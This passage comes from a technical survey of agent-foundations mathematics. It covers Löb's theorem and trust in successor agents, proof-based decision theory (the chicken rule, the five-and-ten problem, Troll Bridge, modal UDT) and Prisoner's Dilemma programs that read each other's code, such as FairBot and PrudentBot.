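An endless sequence of agents that each trust the next carries a different risk, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button at some point. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it to a successor after proving that a later agent will press it. If today's agent may assume that whatever its successor proves is true, it concludes that the button will get pressed and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses it. Each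 agent's conclusion is false, although the agents never contradict themselves. A finite sequence avoids this because the last agent has no successor.

Weaver's own fix is to let the successor think and report conclusions, but allow only the first agent to act. The first agent then has to justify relying on particular conclusions rather than justify handing over control. For a machine that rewrites its own program, Weaver suggests that this could mean protecting some parts of the code from change. The drawback is that the successor never becomes an independent agent.

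Agents can sometimes use Löb's theorem to establish trust. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* considers a chain of agents that can each quit, continue the chain or choose a disastrous option called "Explode". In some versions, a proof that the chain will go well would make it go well, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. But this depends on the order in which the agents consider their options. Trust fails if an agent has to consider "Explode" before it has correctly predicted the result of continuing. The author concludes that such arguments are not a robust basis for trusting successors.

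### Proofs of consistency one case at a time

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that Gödel's theorem leaves more room for self-verification than most people think. Let t:F mean "the number t encodes a proof of F". For any particular t and F, PA proves t:F → F, because if t encodes a proof of F, PA can prove F by the same steps, and if it doesn't, PA refutes t:F. Löb's theorem restricts only □F → F, which covers all values of t at once.

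Artemov uses this difference to prove PA's consistency case by case. A procedure s takes any number x and produces a PA proof that x does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. The procedure bounds the complexity of the formulas in the derivation that x encodes, then uses a definition of truth for formulas up to that bound. PA can express this definition, even though it can't define truth for all formulas. Every line of the derivation is true by this definition and 0 = 1 is not, so 0 = 1 can't be one of the lines. PA also proves that s works for every x.

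PA still doesn't prove the single sentence ¬□⊥. Artemov holds that this sentence is stronger than consistency as Hilbert understood it, which concerns only actual finite derivations. Both sides accept the theorems but disagree about what counts as a proof of consistency. The formal requirement on s is also easy to meet. Artemov describes a trivial procedure that checks whether x encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If it does, the procedure uses the contradiction to prove the required statement, and if it doesn't, the calculation is the proof. PA also proves that this procedure works. To exclude it, Artemov requires an informal mathematical argument behind the formal one.

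The result doesn't remove the obstacle to approving a successor in advance. An agent can safely accept any particular proof that a successor shows it, because it can check the proof. It can also prove in advance that every sentence of the form t:(b → G) → (b → G) has a proof. But to conclude that all of these sentences are true, it would again have to assume that whatever its theory proves is true. The method also has limited use for stronger successors. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that PA can prove the consistency of some stronger theories case by case, but Artemov reports that PA can't do this for any theory that includes PA and the sentence ¬□⊥.

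### Trust without proof

An agent that acts on probabilities doesn't need to prove that its successor will succeed, and Löb's argument no longer applies. Suppose □φ means "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 90%". An agent can give 90% to both φ and φ → ψ but only 80% to ψ, so the second derivability condition fails. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that probabilistic reasoning avoids the obstacle. This doesn't show that such agents will trust their successors, which Demski and colleagues set out to prove under explicit assumptions.

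Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy, which specifies a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's expected value depends only on the behaviour it leads to. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation, which leaves no later decision for it to trust.

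A more realistic version chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Always pressing green would earn more, so the agent would have a reason to modify itself.

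Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the agent faces no such coordination problems, that it knows its own decision rule, and that each self-modification changes only one response without forcing further modifications. Under these and two other assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know which actions it will choose later.

One remaining assumption is very strong. It requires the agent's estimate for "whatever action my rule selects" to be at least as high as its estimate for the best specific action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe their results as sketches and still lack a version for agents that are uncertain about the outcomes of their own calculations.

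*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the obstacle as unsolved for agents that demand proof. Its model of self-improvement requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, which gives no assurance about what the successor does afterwards.

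## Agents that choose by proving what follows from their own action

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents perform an action only after proving that it achieves a goal. An agent with several options can also use proofs to compare them. For each action a, it tries to prove a sentence of the form "if I output a, the payoff is u", then takes the action with the highest proved payoff. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Slepnev (2011) described such an agent, building on an idea he shared with Vladimir Nesov. Slepnev wanted a precise mathematical version of updateless decision theory (UDT).

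In this model, the world is a program U that takes no input and outputs a payoff. The agent is a program A, also without input, that U can run. By the recursion theorem, A can have access to its own code and U's. A uses proofs in PA to reason about U's code. It can't just run U, because U would run A, which would run U again.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers a player two boxes, and the player can take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects, favours taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the first box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, which is taking only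 the second box, since people who do so usually find the million.

As a program, the problem looks like this:

```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    second_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = A()
    return second_box if choice == "one" else second_box + 1000
```

The world runs the agent's code twice, first to predict the choice and then to carry it out. The agent proceeds as follows:

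1. It looks for the payoff of "one". If A() = "one", both calls return "one", so the second box is full and the payoff is 1,000,000. PA proves this conditional from the code of U.
2. It looks for the payoff of "both". If A() = "both", both calls return "both", so the second box is empty and the payoff is 1,000. PA proves this too.
3. It compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and outputs "one".

Both proofs use only the fact that the same program gives the same output both times, so they don't depend on how A works. The agent also doesn't need to know where in U its copies are. If someone rewrites U and PA can prove the two versions equivalent, the same payoffs remain provable.

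The third step assumes that the agent finds no other payoffs for these actions. It might find others, because in logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. If the agent never takes both boxes, it is true that taking both pays $1,000, but also that it pays nothing, or a billion dollars.

### The five-and-ten problem

These empty truths can lead an agent to a bad choice even in a trivial problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the world pays it whatever it takes, so U() = A(). In the version in *Embedded Agency*, the agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of this form:

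"If A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y."

Here x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. With a long enough search, this agent always takes $5, even though $5 is never worth more than $10.

To see why, let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0, which makes $10 look worthless. The argument has four steps:

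1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent then finds a proof that favours $5, so A() = 5.
2. Since U() = A(), the payoff is 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. Since A() is not 10, the "if" clause in the second half of P is false, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

PA can carry out this argument from the two programs' code, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes $5. (With a limited search, the argument also has to show that the proof is short enough for the agent to find.)

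*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. P is true, but its second half is true only because the agent leaves the $10 bill on the table. The agent's error is to treat P as information about what the bill is worth. Thinking for longer can't correct this error, because the proof contains no logical mistake.

The outcome depends on the design of the search. This agent acts only on proofs that $5 pays more, so Löb's theorem leads it to take $5. If it acted only on proofs that $10 pays more, the same reasoning would lead it to take $10. An agent that instead checked the shortest proofs first and acted on the first comparison it proved would take $10 here, because the ordinary proof that $10 pays more is very short. But if the world calculated the same payoffs in a way that is hard to analyse, the ordinary proof would get longer, while the spurious proof that $5 pays more hardly would, since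 it can bypass the calculation.

Checking proofs more carefully doesn't help either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and acts on it only if it validly proves that some action is best. A malicious supplier can give the agent a spurious proof that passes this check. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem.

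Agents that use probabilities have a related difficulty. To estimate the payoff of an action, they usually condition on taking it, which means dividing zero by zero if they are certain they won't. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result may not be sensible. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. A damaged agent would probably also do harmful things, so the agent expects going right to end badly and goes left for that reason.

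### The chicken rule

To avoid spurious proofs, Slepnev's agent first checks whether PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, and if so, it immediately outputs a. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had formulated the rule that April as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

If PA is sound, it can't rule out any of the agent's actions, so the rule never applies. A proof that the agent doesn't take action a would make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. If PA ruled out several actions, the agent would take the first of them, and PA would again have proved something false.

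It follows that PA proves at most one payoff for each action. In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" from the code of U. If PA also proved "if A() = 10, then U() = 0", it would prove A() ≠ 10, and the rule excludes such a proof. So the agent finds a payoff of 5 for taking $5 and 10 for taking $10, and takes $10. In Newcomb's problem, by the same argument, the agent finds only the payoffs 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, so it takes one box.

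No ordinary program can fully follow the rule, because to get past the first step the agent must establish that PA has no proof of A() ≠ a, and an unlimited search that finds nothing never ends. Slepnev therefore gives the agent and the world a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. A search for a proof halts exactly when the proof exists, so the oracle can settle whether PA proves a sentence.

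The oracle also prevents PA from proving what the agent will do. PA can prove what an ordinary program outputs by following the steps of its run, but it can't prove that the oracle's negative answers are correct. That would require proving that some sentence has no proof, which would imply PA's own consistency.

A program can follow a weaker rule that covers only proofs up to a fixed length. PA can still prove what such an agent does, but only with proofs too long for the agent to find. Slepnev objects that such limits are arbitrary constants that the world program does not determine.

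Even with an oracle, the agent can't compare all its actions if PA proves no payoff for one of them. Slepnev calls such a world unfair. He chose not to give unproved payoffs a default value of zero because he didn't want to call the resulting agent optimal. Unfair worlds often arise in games where the players have different payoffs or different algorithms.

According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, agents that learn from experience have a counterpart to the chicken rule, which is to occasionally act at random so that they have some data about every option. *Embedded Agency* adds that the agent must not be able to predict when it will do this, and that the data can still be misleading. Suppose an interviewer can read the code of an agent applying to be a security guard. One random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but an agent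 that stole as a matter of policy would never get the job.

### The same agent in provability logic

No one can run an agent with an oracle, but we can use provability logic to determine what it would do. In *From halting oracles to modal logic*, Fallenstein explains how to translate the agent's program into modal logic. Each call to the oracle checks whether PA proves some sentence φ, so it becomes the formula □φ. The program's code then becomes a definition that we can solve with the modal fixed-point theorem.

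*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which Slepnev posted under the name cousin_it, starts with the simplest case. Let A be "the agent acts" and O "the good outcome occurs". The agent acts exactly when PA proves that acting leads to the good outcome, so A ↔ □(A → O). The solution depends on how the world determines O:

| World | Definition of A | Solution for A | Is O true? |
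|---|---|---|---|
| O always occurs | A ↔ □(A → ⊤) | true | yes |
| O never occurs | A ↔ □¬A | □⊥ | no |
| O occurs if the agent acts | A ↔ □(A → A) | true | yes |
| O occurs if the agent doesn't act | A ↔ □¬A | □⊥ | yes |

⊤ is a sentence that is always true. If PA is consistent, □⊥ is false, so the agent doesn't act in the second and fourth rows. It gets the good outcome in every world where that is possible.

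In general, suppose there are m actions and n outcomes, numbered from best to worst. A decision problem is a list of formulas P₁, …, Pₙ about the actions, where Pⱼ states when outcome j occurs. A decision theory is a list of formulas T₁, …, Tₘ about the outcomes, where Tᵢ states when the agent takes action i. GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. The decision theory's formulas must also be modalized, meaning that outcomes appear only inside boxes, because the agent can prove things about the world but can't run it. Actions can appear outside boxes in the problem's formulas because the world can run the agent.

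To find out what happens when a theory faces a problem, we solve both sets of definitions together:

Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(U₁, …, Uₙ) and Uⱼ ↔ Pⱼ(A₁, …, Aₘ).

Substituting the second set into the first puts every A on the right-hand side inside a box. The modal fixed-point theorem then implies that a solution exists and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. The agent's choice and its outcome are thus a joint fixed point of the decision theory and the problem.

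The modal version of UDT tries the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions in order and takes the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome occurs". If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes action 1.

This agent needs no separate chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, PA would also prove that if the agent takes this action, it gets the best outcome, because a false "if" clause implies anything. The agent would find such a proof in its first round of checks.

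Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem checks the $5 bill first, and let F be "the agent takes $5". The agent first checks whether PA proves that taking $5 pays 10. Since taking $5 pays 5, PA could prove this only by proving ¬F. If that fails, the agent checks whether PA proves that taking $10 pays 10, which it does. So the agent takes $5 exactly when the first check succeeds, which gives F ↔ □¬F. The solution is F ↔ □⊥, and □⊥ is false, so the agent takes $10.

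Some spurious proofs remain possible, but they don't stop the agent from getting the best outcome. If the agent checks the $10 bill first, PA can prove that the agent takes $10, and therefore also that "if it takes $5, the payoff is 10". Fallenstein pointed this out in a comment on Slepnev's post.

### When the modal agent does as well as possible

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT is optimal on a precisely defined class of fair problems. A problem is provably extensional if GL proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. In symbols, GL proves

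(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a and b stand for two complete lists of actions and each ↔ applies item by item. Any problem in which the agent's action never appears inside a box meets this condition. Newcomb's problem does so if the predictor runs the agent's code, as in the program above.

For every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, gets the best outcome that any agent can get. In such a problem, each action i leads to one fixed outcome f(i). Let φ state the outcome of every action, and let i be the first action with the best outcome. With φ as an axiom, the agent can prove that i leads to f(i), so its search stops there at the latest. It can't stop earlier with a proof of a better outcome, because all its axioms are true and no better outcome is achievable.

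The theorem is less impressive than it sounds, since φ gives the agent the answer, but two refinements make it more informative. At Paul Christiano's suggestion, Fallenstein compared modal UDT with any other modal decision theory T on the same problem. Modal UDT does at least as well as T if modal UDT's axioms are true and let it prove which action T takes and which outcome T gets. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that φ doesn't need to mention the problem. Adding ¬□ⁿ⊥ for a large enough n is sufficient, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ preceded by n boxes.

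This works because adding ¬□ⁿ⊥ as an axiom rules out the first n worlds in the chain, and every modal sentence without variables has the same truth value in all worlds past some point. With a large enough n, the agent can therefore prove or refute every sentence that matters to the problem.

But no single n is large enough for every problem. An informal argument by the LessWrong user drnickbone inspired Fallenstein to construct an "evil" problem for each decision theory T. The problem computes which action T takes when facing this same problem. Any agent that takes that action gets the second-best outcome, and any other agent gets the best. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while some agent that always takes one fixed action does better. The problem is still provably extensional, because T's action, which it compares with the agent's, is a fixed sentence. The construction uses the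 same diagonal argument as before, with a decision theory in place of a predictor.

We can calculate what happens to modal UDT with plain PA in its own evil problem with two actions. It always gets the second-best outcome, and PA proves this. So at the start of its search, "action 1 leads to the best outcome" is equivalent to "the agent doesn't take action 1", and the same holds for action 2. The choice at each world is:

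| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reason | PA "proves" that the agent doesn't take 1 | PA "proves" that the agent doesn't take 2 | neither proof exists, and 1 leads to the second-best outcome |

The first agent takes action 1 in world 2 and every later world. If we add ¬□□⊥ as an axiom, which rules out worlds 0 and 1, a second agent can prove that the first takes action 1. The second agent takes action 2 and gets the best outcome, but it has its own evil problem.

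Whether this counts as a failure depends on the comparison. A different agent in this agent's place can do better. But if the same agent had chosen differently, the problem would have matched that choice too, and the agent would still have received the second-best outcome.

The guarantee also fails when a problem depends on what PA can prove about the agent. In one such problem, the agent can do a or not, and the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that it does a. In a second, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that it doesn't. An agent that always does a succeeds in the first, and one that never does a succeeds in the second, but no modal decision theory succeeds in both. At world 0 every boxed sentence is true, so a modalized theory makes the same choice there whatever problem it faces. To succeed in both, it would have to do a there in the first problem and not do a there in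 the second. The optimality theorem therefore applies to Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs the agent, but not when the predictor relies on proofs about it.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* (Demski 2019) presents a problem in which the protection against spurious proofs itself leads to strange reasoning. All of the results are due to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent gets 10 for a safe crossing, −10 for an explosion and 0 for staying.

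Since PA is in fact consistent, an agent that always crosses gets 10. Modal UDT stays, because PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The argument runs inside PA:

1. Suppose that φ has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. Staying provably pays 0, so the agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing pays 10.
3. PA then proves that crossing pays both −10 and 10, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. It also proves that the agent does cross, because it can verify the proof that led the agent to cross. So PA is inconsistent.
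4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

This shows that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. The chain of worlds gives the same result, since "the agent crosses" is equivalent to □⊥.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would cause an explosion, not to its decision to stay. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that crossing is safe. That is a reason to be uncertain about the bridge, but the agent reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by walking across.

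A stronger theory helps with this particular troll. The payoffs depend on the agent's action only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional and Fallenstein's theorem applies. With the consistency of PA as an extra axiom, the agent proves that crossing gives a payoff of 10, so it crosses. The difficulty returns if the troll instead tests the consistency of whatever theory the agent uses.

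The mistake is clearer in a version with probabilities. This agent gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. Its chicken rule is to cross if it gives crossing probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Then it would never cross for the expected payoff, so if it crosses, it does so because of the chicken rule, and the bridge explodes. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing yields −10.

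An agent of this kind would refuse to cross even if an explosion meant losing only 0.000001, because it considers the explosion certain if it crosses. It should be able to weigh a small risk against a large gain. Demski adds that an agent that learns probabilities for mathematical statements can cross safely many times, gaining 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

One commenter defended the reasoning as sane, arguing that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent. Demski replied with an analogy from chess. A player shouldn't reject a move on the grounds that only a bad player would make it and a bad player would then blunder. The player has to examine the move's consequences first, without assuming that making it is a sign of incompetence. The agent at the bridge instead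 rejects crossing because only an inconsistent agent would cross.

Without some form of the chicken rule, proof-based agents fall for spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem, but the rule leaves them open to the argument about the bridge. *Troll Bridge* considers giving up the rule, but only if something else can block the spurious proofs, which are much more common. It also considers accepting that the problem may be too hard.

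### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

The output of a program with fixed code and no input is a mathematical fact. If A outputs 10, then "A() = 5" is false in the same way as "2 + 2 = 5", so when A asks what would happen if it took the $5 bill, it is supposing something mathematically impossible. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls conditionals with impossible "if" clauses counterpossibles and argues that decision theory needs them.

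The dispute over such suppositions has centred on functional decision theory (FDT), which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) presents as an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, explains the difference in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of the algorithm. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is one such instance, so FDT recommends taking one box.

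The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed a paper on FDT by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal and published his criticisms. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that the theory asks agents to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output, without explaining how to work out what would then happen. He has three worries about this:

- In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT works in this way, then taking both boxes would leave the second box empty, and it would also leave it full.
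- An agent that makes such a supposition presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Its revised beliefs then break the laws of probability.
- Theories of supposition deal best with particular events at particular times. A claim about what a function outputs is general, and it is unclear what else to hold fixed. If the function gave a different answer in one decision problem, would its answers in other problems change too?

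The first worry is the five-and-ten problem in philosophical terms, and the chicken rule partly answers it. The agent considers only what PA can derive from a false supposition, not everything that follows from it in mathematics as a whole. Since PA can't prove that the agent won't take a given action, supposing that the agent takes it doesn't let PA derive every statement.

The remaining suppositions are peculiar, though. In the modal version of the five-and-ten problem, "the agent takes $5" is equivalent to □⊥, so the agent takes $5 only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent. This is harmless because the bill is worth $5 at that world too. In Troll Bridge the agent also crosses only at world 0, but the payoff for crossing depends on whether PA is consistent, so the agent judges the bridge by the one case in which it is unsafe.

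Another approach ranks the consequences of an impossible supposition by proof length. It holds that B would be true if A were true when there is a short proof of B from A. *Counterfactual Induction* turns this idea into a method that gives definite answers about impossible situations. The method replaces probability distributions with a more general kind of valuation, which accepts Schwarz's second point and gives up the usual laws. But Eisenstat devised the example behind Troll Bridge as an objection to using proof length this way. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, he argues that a consequence can have a short proof even if it would not really happen.

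In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) doubts that there is one correct procedure. He compares these conditionals to subjective probabilities, where many different sets of beliefs can be rational if each set is coherent. An agent could then prove that crossing leads to an explosion and still expect a good result from crossing, which blocks the argument in Troll Bridge. This leaves open which rules of coherence the agent's expectations should follow.

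Schwarz suggests avoiding impossible suppositions. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a in this problem", which is an ordinary possibility, since such agents can exist. Fallenstein's theorem similarly evaluates an action by what an agent that simply takes it would receive. Someone outside the problem can do this easily by replacing the agent in the world program with another. An agent inside the world first has to find every part of that world that depends on its choice, including copies and predictions. Nesov made this point in the discussion of Slepnev's model, remarking that anyone who could find all those parts would already have solved the problem. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that FDT's defenders admit they lack a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

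## Programs that read each other's code and cooperate

In a program game, a program has to reason about another program, which may be reasoning about it. The simplest programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma compare their own source code with the opponent's. Others search for proofs about the opponent's behaviour, or run the opponent's code.

### Cooperating with exact copies

Barasz and colleagues give the name CliqueBot to the program that McAfee and Howard found, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. It can get its own code in the same way as the Python quine:

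```
s = 's = %r\nprint("C" if opponent == s %% s else "D")'
print("C" if opponent == s % s else "D")
```

The variable `opponent` holds the opponent's text, which the game supplies. The program prints C if that text matches its own, `s % s`.

If both players submit this program, each earns 2. If one player switches to a different text, the other player's program finds no match and defects, so the player who switched earns 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two copies form an equilibrium.

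Adding a comment is enough to destroy this cooperation. Suppose one player adds "# version 2" at the end of the program and changes nothing else. The new text doesn't match the original's, so the original defects. The new version still rebuilds the text without the comment, so its result matches the original, and it cooperates and earns −1. It defects against its own copies because their text includes the comment. If the player adds the comment to the template too, the new version cooperates with its copies, but it and the original defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

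A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would have to know them in advance and include only programs that cooperate with the new version. Nakayama used the recursion theorem to extend Howard's program so that it also recognises similar programs, given a mechanical test of similarity. Such a test could ignore comments and variable names. But by Rice's theorem, no mechanical test accepts exactly the programs that behave like a given one.

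In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan recalls a tournament of short JavaScript programs and says that simple textual checks can be better than nothing when there is little time to analyse an opponent.

Comparing texts can also support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that a combination of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can reach it by choosing their actions independently, perhaps at random, and each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the others did their worst. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0. So both players could submit a text that, if the opponent's text matches, tells player 1 to always cooperate and player 2 to defect half the time. Player 1 then earns 0.5 on average and player 2 earns 2.5. Player 1 has no reason to switch,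 because player 2 would defect against any other program and player 1 would earn at most 0.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, so its choice depends on the opponent's behaviour rather than how the opponent's code is written. Slepnev first showed that FairBot cooperates with itself, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof.

Suppose two players write FairBot in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Their rules give two equations:

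A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

PA then proves each of these lines:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | the two equations |
| 2 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | a proof of both gives a proof of each |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A and B | Löb's theorem, line 3 |

Both programs find their proofs and cooperate. The argument relies only on the rule they share, so they still cooperate if their comments differ or they are written in different programming languages.

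If PA is sound, FairBot is also unexploitable, since it cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent does too. This makes two FairBots an equilibrium. A player who switches to a program that defects earns 0, because FairBot defects too, and one who switches to a program that cooperates earns at most 2.

The two programs don't need to use the same theory. They cooperate as long as both theories prove everything PA proves and PA can verify this. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that uses PA plus "PA is consistent" and another that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent". They cooperate although their theories contradict each other. However, the second program's false axiom allows it to be exploited. If it plays against a program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, its theory proves that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and the opponent defects.

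FairBot's proof search has no limit, so no real program can always complete it. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat their agents as formulas of arithmetic. An agent cooperates if its formula is true of the opponent's code and defects if it is false. Versions that only search for proofs up to a fixed length can also cooperate, but showing this takes a more delicate argument.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 where it could have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues think people who see this as decent are imagining the program as a person. In their deliberately silly comparison, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates,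 and nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating.

Their alternative is PrudentBot, which runs two searches. It cooperates with an opponent X exactly when

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The second search tests whether X responds to its opponents at all.

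CooperateBot fails this test. It cooperates with DefectBot, and PA+1, being sound, doesn't prove otherwise. PrudentBot therefore defects and earns 3.

FairBot passes. Let P be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and F be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

1. PA+1 proves that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. It therefore proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot's second search succeeds.
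2. PA can verify that PA+1 has this proof. Only the first search is then in doubt, so PA proves P ↔ □F.
3. FairBot's own rule gives F ↔ □P.

These are the equations of two FairBots, so both programs cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copies for the same reason.

The second search would fail in PA, because PA can't prove that FairBot's own search finds no proof. If both searches used PA+1, PrudentBot still wouldn't cooperate with itself, because proving that it defects against DefectBot would require the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove. The second search needs a stronger theory than the first. Using an even stronger theory for the second search lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no extra risk, as long as the theory is sound.

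The table lists the row program's action first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | D, C | D, D | C, C | D, D | D, D |
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |

### What these programs can't achieve

Barasz and colleagues study a general class called modal agents, whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's actions, either against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because it can treat two programs differently even when PA proves that they always act alike.

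PrudentBot consults a third program, DefectBot. A modal agent needs some such check to provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent X considers only how its opponent acts towards X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can verify that proof, so it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. CooperateBot provably cooperates with X as well, so X cannot distinguish the two opponents and cooperates with both.

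No program does best against every opponent, since for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. The problem remains when the opponents are restricted to modal agents. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it rewards foolish cooperation and defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot. More generally, whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

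JustBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so it makes the same choice as FairBot against every opponent. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can exploit JustBot, defecting while JustBot cooperates. A modal agent can't do this because it can't tell JustBot from FairBot.

The last obstacle is a family of programs called WaitFairBot, numbered by K. In the chain of worlds, program K defects at worlds 0 to K, just as DefectBot would. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot does so at every world from some world n onwards. If K is greater than n, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot at world K, because up to that point WaitFairBot has behaved exactly like DefectBot. WaitFairBot cooperates later only if the agent cooperates from world K onwards, so both keep defecting. Every such agent therefore fails to cooperate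 with some program that would have cooperated in return.

Barasz and colleagues suspect that TrollBot and JustBot would not arise in practice, and that PrudentBot is good enough for the agents that might. They have not proved this, and they leave open whether the best modal agent can be usefully defined.

### Payor's lemma

The argument for FairBot depends on Löb's theorem, whose proof needs the specially constructed sentence ψ. James Payor found a lemma that can replace the theorem here, and its proof needs no such sentence. The lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

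| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | first and second conditions, line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | first condition, line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

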